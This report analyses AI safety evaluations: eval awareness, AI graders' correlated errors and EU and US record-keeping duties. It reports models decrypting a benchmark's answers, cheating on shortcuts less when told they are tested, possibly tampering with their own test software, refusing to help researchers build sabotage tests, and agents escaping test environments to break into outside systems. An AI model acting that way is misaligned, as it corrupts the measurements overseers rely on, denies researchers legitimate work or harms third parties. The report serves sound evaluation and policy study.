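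Automated tests also supply new items. BrowseComp, a fixed, public test, asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A Petri conversation has no answer key to find, and the auditor writes new details each time. The standard seeds are public, though, so a model's training data may include the basic plot even if the names and documents are new.

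### What automated tests leave out

Running the tests more times will not reveal a fault that none of the seeds brings out. Most of Petri's standard seeds came from the staff of one developer, whose way of choosing them may favour familiar kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, including about behaviours that may matter only in more capable future models, and then to try their drafts on a few models and drop any that seem unlikely to be informative. Older models can help in these trials because they misbehave more readily. But a seed that only a future model would react to may look useless and never reach the library.

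The auditor narrows the range further, because it fills in whatever the seed leaves open with the kinds of scenarios that particular model tends to produce. If a developer and an outside evaluator both use the same Claude model as auditor, they may write different seeds and still get similar hospitals, managers and opportunities to lie. Using GPT-5.1 as a second auditor, as Anthropic did for version 2.0, is an easy partial remedy. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that using current AI systems as auditors puts "fundamental limits" on the tests.

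Some dangers also depend on how people react, which models may not simulate accurately. Anthropic measured how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign had worked on simulated people, not real ones.

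### Settings that look like tests

Souly and colleagues divide the clues that models use to recognise tests into those in the environment, such as a user who writes strangely, and those in the task itself, such as an offer of unusual power over other AI models. Better software can remove clues in the environment, but removing those in the task would often defeat the purpose of the test.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether real deployment materials make AI-run tests harder to distinguish from real use. They gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code to build its settings from. A judge model compared each test transcript with transcripts of real use and guessed which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the test as real half the time. In coding tasks that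 tempted the target to cheat, it picked the test 4.6% of the time without the real materials and 32.8% with them. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding the materials alone left the rate near zero. Rewriting the seed instructions raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Models can also mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially suspicious of real transcripts in which users had asked for something harmful. This offers some reassurance. Souly and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in a test is still a fair guide if the model also suspects a test when it meets the same task in real use. The argument fails if the model can tell a staged emergency from a real one. UK AISI reports that all four models in its later round could reliably distinguish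 its scenarios from real use when asked. However, if the real transcripts were mostly routine work, the models may only have recognised that the stakes in the scenarios were unusually high.

Newer models are more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had AI investigators examine the model's internal workings during its automated audits. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate,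 readers cannot tell how much to discount a good score.

Small experiments suggest that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

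Knowing that it is being tested does not always improve a model's results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the model was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. For evaluators, hiding a test's purpose may therefore matter more than hiding the fact that it is a test.

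Developers can avoid much of the artificiality by checking a model's behaviour in real conversations with users, which OpenAI describes as a complement to written tests. But this works less well for rare behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research, which few real users give a model the chance to do.

### Models that repair their own tests

A model can also influence a test by working on the software that runs it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

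A small change to the test software can move a score across a threshold. Suppose that in the hospital hacking test, 8 of the 40 practice networks crash, and the model breaks into 19 of the other 32. If the repaired software counts crashes as failures, the score is 19 out of 40, just below the threshold of 20. If it excludes the crashed networks, the score is 19 out of 32, or 59%, well above the equivalent threshold of 50%. Either rule might look reasonable to a tired engineer, and a model could propose the one that keeps the score below the threshold as easily by accident as on purpose.

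Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The argument is circular to the extent that this finding came from tests the model had helped to repair or analyse, because successful tampering would also leave no evidence. Outside tests help address this problem. UK AISI included Opus 4.6 in a later round of testing and found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research, a behaviour close to such tampering.

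Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, reports that one of Peter Wildeford's main concerns was how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done themselves. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had allowed too little time for testing, but he would probably have been comfortable with the release if the tests had been done properly.

Models have also openly interfered with test-building. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help UK AISI's researchers format the descriptions of their sabotage scenarios, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception. In another case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher had written out a justification, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then. Researchers can see from a refusal that they need to do the job another way,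 which they could not see from a subtly bad repair.

Anthropic has since given the target model a larger role in its own testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company used to choose a version of its previous leading model as auditor and grader, to avoid having a model mark its own work. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Score trends were consistent, and Anthropic found no sign that the model favoured itself. The comparison is a useful check for favouritism, but both auditors came from the same developer and may have overlooked the same situations. An auditor from another company would be a better check for such shared oversights.

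## AI models as graders and how independent their verdicts are

When a developer uses its own model to grade its tests, an obvious way to make the verdicts more independent is to add a grader from another company. The second grader helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Why AI models do the grading

A short program can check whether a model found a secret string, but it can't detect a subtle lie in a long conversation. People can, but the work is slow. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports about 2,600 automated investigations of each model it compared, most of them containing many conversations. At 20 minutes per investigation, a person would need nearly 870 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read one model's set once.

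Human grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models' answers to business problems, warns that newer models become harder to add as the organisation loses access to those experts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human graders also disagree with one another, which limits reproducibility when tests run continuously during training.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the first influential case for AI graders. By then, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators who use AI graders now either treat the grades as correct or apply rough corrections to them.

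A single AI grader may be biased toward longer answers, the answer shown first, or its own answers. Evaluators therefore often use a panel of models and take a vote or an average, hoping that the biases cancel out. This works very well when the graders' errors are independent. If nine such graders are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right 90% of the time.

### The effective number of graders

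Suppose that k graders mark the same transcripts, that each grader's errors have a variance of σ², and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ (the measure used earlier for two tests). The variance of the panel's average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n independent graders would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

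n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The value of n falls from k when there is no correlation to 1 when correlation is perfect, however large the panel. In between, n can never exceed 1/ρ, because each new grader mostly repeats what the others have contributed. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for people interviewed in clusters, such as neighbours, whose answers tend to be alike.

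| Graders on the panel | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

### Nine graders, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as graders, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured how the errors of all 36 pairs correlated. The graders labelled 1,000 items from each of three existing collections. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one collection, the graders instead chose the likelier of two explanations. Each item had already been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

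The mean correlation in the first collection was 0.391, so nine graders are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.18, independent graders. Adding more similar graders could not raise this number above about 2.6. For the other two collections, the equivalent numbers of independent graders were 2.35 and 2.48.

To measure how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated graders that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. In the first collection, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is 22 points lower and barely better than the best single grader's 71.8%. In the other two collections, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of the simulated majority and did worse than the best single grader. Differences in item difficulty, which the simulation allowed for, explained only a small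 part of the shortfall. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

Unanimous verdicts were also much less reliable than they look. All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

In language inference, the "correct" answer is sometimes just the more popular one, so nine graders who share an "error" may share a defensible reading. This explains at most part of the correlation, because the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People aren't fully independent by this measure either. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

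Kohli tested no safety transcripts, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. In a further test, the graders chose the better of two chatbot answers, and the effective number was 1.99, but this was still a choice between fixed options. Kohli accepts that correlations may differ for longer, open-ended material.

A larger panel doesn't seem to help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli got from nine models. They also had a panel of 32 decide whether public comments were toxic, a task closer to safety. That panel provided 1.68 effective votes, which by the formula implies a mean correlation of about 0.58.

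Li and his colleagues warn against treating such figures as a fixed property of a panel. When they instead measured how well the 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item, the panels were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. The lower figures are more relevant to a regulator who wants a yes or no on whether a transcript shows deception.

### Graders from the same family

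*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

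Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Each grader overstated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. Each grader also understated the scores of models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

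Claude models conducted and scored the main behavioural audit in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 graded about 1,000 conversations per model on how well the model followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Opus 4.8 ranked first or statistically tied with the best model on all 15 scales. One criticism of the card is that its evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect a shared way of reasoning more than good behaviour by Opus 4.8.

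Anthropic concedes that the constitution scores assigned by an AI model "may inherit that model's biases", but doesn't think this contributed much to the strong results. To support this, it tested whether graders score work more generously when they believe it is Claude's. This test would detect favouritism towards a name, but not an assumption that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 share. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also used a single model family in its experiments, and acknowledges that it cannot separate the faults of AI graders in general from those of that family.

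Outside Anthropic, Meridian Labs and UK AISI ran Petri on Opus 4.8 and its rivals, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as graders. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures. Simple favouritism by Claude graders towards Claude models is therefore unlikely to explain this result, although the comparison used only about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's own audit.

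Choosing graders from different companies reduces their correlation only modestly. In Kohli's main collection, pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors even when they come from different companies. The best models, which an evaluator would probably choose as graders, may therefore be the least able to correct each other's errors.

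### Three organisations, three companies' models

Suppose a developer grades its transcripts with a Claude model, an external evaluator grades them again with a GPT model, and the regulator uses Gemini. If all three report that the target model is safe, the regulator may still have fewer than three independent opinions.

In Kohli's data, the correlation was 0.603 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.588 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.52 between GPT-4o and Gemini. The mean is 0.57, so the three graders are roughly equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.57), or about 1.4, independent opinions. Without the regulator's own grader, the other two are equivalent to about 1.3, so the regulator's grader adds a little over a tenth of an opinion. Even at the lower average correlation for Kohli's whole panel, the three would be equivalent to only 1.7.

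The estimate comes from older models on a different task, so the true figure for safety transcripts could be higher or lower. The toxicity result of Li and colleagues, from another panel and task, also happens to point to 1.4. Kohli recommends caution whenever a panel's effective number is less than half its size, and 1.4 is just under half of 3.

The calculation also assumes that all three organisations grade the same transcripts. If each runs its own test, the different scenarios may reveal faults that no grader could find in a single shared set of transcripts. But if all three graders classify a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, it will pass all three tests.

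### Checking graders against people

The effective number measures redundancy, not quality. If every grader were right 99.9% of the time, a regulator would have little reason to care that the remaining errors overlapped. How much the overlap matters therefore depends on how accurate AI graders are on the sort of material that safety tests produce.

Some AI graders agree closely with human graders. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests AI agents using detailed marking rules. On 941 decisions, GPT-5.5 matched a human grader 96% of the time, about as often as it matched itself on a second run. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for undesirable behaviour in conversation. Its AI grader agreed with people on 86.7% of labels, close to the 88.9% agreement between pairs of people.

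AI graders do worse where the rules are vaguer or the evidence is scattered. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 runs by coding agents. AI graders did well on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to judge from a long log whether it had followed its instructions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit violence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at RAND, an American research organisation, that makes small edits to answers and checks whether a grader's scores respond as they should. The paper reports that none of the four graders it tried was reliable across all four tests.

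An AI grader can agree with a human on most responses and still produce a large error in the overall result. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI grader with a human on 855 responses from agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. The two agreed on 86.8% of the responses, but the grader called 287 (34%) unsafe, and the human upheld only 175 of those (61%). The human judged 21% of all the responses unsafe. The grader missed only two of these, so its errors overstated the danger, but a more lenient grader could have the same rate of agreement and miss many unsafe responses.

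Evaluators can correct for such a bias. The AI model grades everything, people label a small random sample, and evaluators adjust the overall score by the average difference between the human and AI grades on that sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much this can reduce human labelling. If r is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones, the best possible method needs (1 − r²) times as many human labels as an evaluation without an AI grader, for the same precision. They proved that r² is at most one half when the grader is right no more often than the target model. In that case, an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, even if the AI model grades a million transcripts.

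When an AI grader makes at least as many mistakes as the target model has failures, its mistakes obscure much of what it could reveal. In a safety test this can happen even with a very good grader, because failures are rare. Suppose that experts would call 20 of 1,000 transcripts unsafe, and that an AI grader catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 46 safe ones. It agrees with the experts 95% of the time, yet it reports 62 unsafe transcripts, about three times the true number. Its verdicts have a correlation of about 0.44 with the experts', so using it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 19%. A grader that passed every transcript would agree with the experts 98% of the time but would not reduce the number of labels needed at all.

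In experiments on two standard tests, Dorner and colleagues found that using model graders rarely cut the number of human labels needed by half, and often cut it by much less. This limit doesn't apply where marking is much easier than the task, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Choosing the human sample more cleverly may also help a little. Catching a lie may be easier than telling a convincing one, but an evaluator would need human labels to find out.

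Those labels take a lot of work to collect when the behaviour is rare. In the invented example, the grader passed 938 transcripts, of which 4 were unsafe. To find these, experts would have to read about 235 passed transcripts for each miss. The *EUDAIMONIA* check used 90 items, which is enough to show that a grader can broadly apply the rules but far too few to measure misses this rare. The labelling also has to be repeated, since a sample labelled for last year's model may be of little use for this year's. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every combination of grader and target model separately, because a grader's bias depends on which model it is marking.

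### Other kinds of grader, and reported disagreement

If language models share mistakes, a grader that works differently might not make them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. The paper compared both with three ordinary language models on 5,003 marking decisions that people had also made, covering chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and other material.

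The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Both kinds of grader also tended to make the same errors. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of this overlap may be due to noisy human labels or to marking conventions that nobody told the graders about. The Decider is also more closely related to the language models than it seems, because Perplexity built it by further training a language model, Alibaba's Qwen.

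Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with ideal settings. Decision models therefore mainly save money, which an evaluator could spend on human labels.

Ordinary programs are probably less likely than a second AI grader to repeat the first one's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for using fixed, rule-based checks alongside AI graders. A program that checks a log to see whether a file was deleted can have bugs, but a persuasive explanation from the target model won't change its result. However, someone has to write such a check for each test, and it works only if the misconduct leaves a definite trace, which a misleading answer to a worried patient may not.

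Evaluators can also choose panel members that differ in the mistakes they make. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with weaker models that made different mistakes. Their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly. They needed human labels to identify the right replacements, so this remedy increases the number of labels evaluators need.

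The easiest remedy is to report each grader's verdict on each transcript instead of only an average or a majority. Disagreement helps identify less reliable verdicts. In Kohli's main collection, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. The Petri comparison for Opus 4.8 gives the average of the three companies' graders, so a reader can't tell whether a middling score means that all three gave middling scores or that one gave a much worse score than the others.

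Acting on disagreements between graders takes much more work than publishing them. Kohli's nine graders disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three small models from different families to grade about 280,000 responses to a mixture of safety and general tests, and they were unanimous on only about 22%. People would have had to decide more than 200,000 remaining cases. An evaluator would have to sample the disputed cases, and should also sample the unanimous ones, because nothing else on the record would reveal an error that every grader shares. In Kohli's main collection, a random check of 100 unanimous verdicts would have found about nine errors.

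## What evaluation records the law can demand

To recheck a grader's verdicts, an official needs the transcripts, the verdicts and the marking guide, all of which the developer usually has. The law can require a developer to keep these records, send them to a regulator, or publish them. Wider access can put more of the company's secrets at risk, so legislators usually ask for less detail in published records than in private ones.

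### The European file

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Open-source models are exempt, except the advanced ones that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

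artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents. Section 2, which covers only models with systemic risk, asks for a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Developers must also describe any adversarial testing by their own staff or outsiders. Article 55(1) of the AI Act creates the underlying duty to test these models, and adds a duty to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

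In the hospital example, the developer could write that it ran the model on 40 practice networks, counted the secret strings the model found, and recorded a score of 4. That covers the criterion, the metric and the result. Section 2 doesn't mention the number of attempts, the limit of 200 commands or the software, although an official could argue that a "detailed description" should include them.

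*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that regulators leave such matters open on purpose, because evaluation methods change quickly and detailed rules would soon be obsolete. The drawback is that each developer has to decide for itself what an adequate evaluation is. The Commission could narrow this freedom without a new law, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annex XI as technology develops. It could, for example, add the harness's name and version to the list.

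### The Model Report

Most leading developers have promised more than the Annex requires by signing the Code of Practice. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories give the AI Office a Model Report, unprompted, by the time they put a model on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires them to. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it immediately sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

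The report must include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For these evaluations, it must describe:

- how the developer conducted them, and which tests and tasks it used
- how it scored the answers
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare across versions of the model and test settings, and with human scores where these exist

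Signatories also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later. Signatories must include any transcript that matters for understanding a risk, even if it was not randomly chosen.

These duties cover most parts of the instrument. The Code calls threat modelling "risk modelling", and the results go into the report. The developer's framework defines the risk levels that serve as pass marks, and the report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how large a safety margin the developer allowed. In the hospital test, a description of the elicitation that did not mention the single attempt per network would be hard to defend.

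It is less certain that the Code requires details of the harness and the grader. It doesn't expressly require the developer to name its test software, give the version, or identify the AI model that did the grading. "How the model evaluations were scored" should cover the grader on any sensible reading, but a developer could write only "an automated grader with a marking guide". The Code's glossary mentions giving evaluation code and data securely to the AI Office, but only as one example of how a developer might show that its results are reproducible. The developer also has no duty to find out or report whether an outside evaluator used the same tools.

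The developer must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Anthropic disclosed in a system card that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software. This item calls for signatories to disclose such use to the AI Office as well.

The report must explain why the developer chose its external evaluators and describe the access and resources they received. It must also include their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent external evaluator took part, the developer must justify that under the Code's exceptions.

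Signatories must also keep the Model Report current. For their most capable models on the market, they send an updated version at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. They must also update the report if new developments materially undermine their tests or improve the available methods. Each update includes a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

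Besides the Model Report, signatories keep a second set of records for ten years after the model's release, including a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. The Code's transparency chapter, also from the European Commission (2025), treats this as the way signatories meet their duties under Section 2 of Annex XI. Signatories must also record the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. This could matter if a developer tested ten snapshots and released the one that passed. The Model Report describes the versions that the developer releases or uses, and it isn't clear that the nine abandoned snapshots belong in it. The decision to abandon them probably belongs in the record of key decisions.

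The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories may remove commercially sensitive material.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of these risks, the results,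 and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to list test items, software or graders.

The same developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer that breaks its own framework, or does not publish everything required, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

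New York nearly required much more detailed records. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The developer in the hospital example would have had to record the number of attempts, the command limit and probably the harness version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, which requires summaries.

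The European and American rules overlap enough for a company to draft for both at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and then on SB 53. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, offers a single standard for the internal-use reporting that IAPS finds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. These reports cover a period that release documents can miss. IAPS notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

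The federal government may still override the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could override them by passing the draft House bill described earlier.

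| Record | Who writes it | When | Who reads it | Must it name the instruments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, Annex XI Section 2 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Kept up to date | AI Office and national authorities, on request | In part: strategies, criteria and metrics |
| EU Model Report | Signatories of the Code | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | AI Office | Mostly: tasks, scoring and elicitation, but no express duty to name software or grader |
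| Summary of the Model Report | Signatories of the Code | Where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The public | No |
| California release report | Large developers | By release of a new model | The public | No: summaries of assessments and results |
| California internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | No |
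| New York safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 | The public | No express duty to list software or graders |

### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

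Most of the known questions were not about evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv that over 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a smaller group of developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

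Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they were among the recipients. The answers do not appear to have become public by early December.

The question about external evaluators is the most relevant here, since the AI Office could learn from the answer whether outsiders had the time and access to build their own test. None of the reported questions covers which harness or grader a developer uses.

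The AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. To compel an answer, the Commission must issue a formal decision. The AI Act's text makes no such distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". In practice, the procedure may still resemble that of competition law. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which silence can lead to a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine under the Act as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

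The Commission sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

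Both companies replied. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that officials were still assessing the answers. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Necessity, secrecy and scope

The Commission may request the documentation that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and Article 91 itself sets no further test. The Commission may request "any additional information" only if this is necessary to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, also requires the burden of a request to be reasonable for its purpose.

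These conditions can invalidate a badly drafted request. In a 2016 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands for information from several cement companies because the Commission had explained too vaguely what it was investigating. An official who asked a developer for "all evaluation logs" without giving a reason would risk having the request annulled too. A request for the logs of the hospital test, to check whether the command limit had lowered the score, would be much safer and easier to answer.

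A company cannot withhold a file from the AI Office solely because it contains trade secrets. Articles 53 and 55 both provide for the Office to receive trade secrets, subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Those rules require officials to protect the material, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it, so a company can insist on secure handling. Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information from published records, as the redaction rules in the Code and in SB 53 show.

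It is less clear whether the law can demand records of models that the developer never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in one of the summer's break-ins. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the Act. If such a model falls outside the Act, its developer never had to create an Article 53 file for it. California requires internal-use summaries whether or not the developer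 releases the model.

### Answers that would incriminate the company

If the AI Office suspects that a developer tested its model inadequately, which could breach Article 55, can the developer refuse to answer questions on the ground that it would incriminate itself?

EU courts have addressed what records a regulator can demand mainly in competition cases. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. It cannot compel answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself. The AI Act doesn't refer to this rule, but it also lets the Commission investigate and fine companies, so the courts would probably apply something similar.

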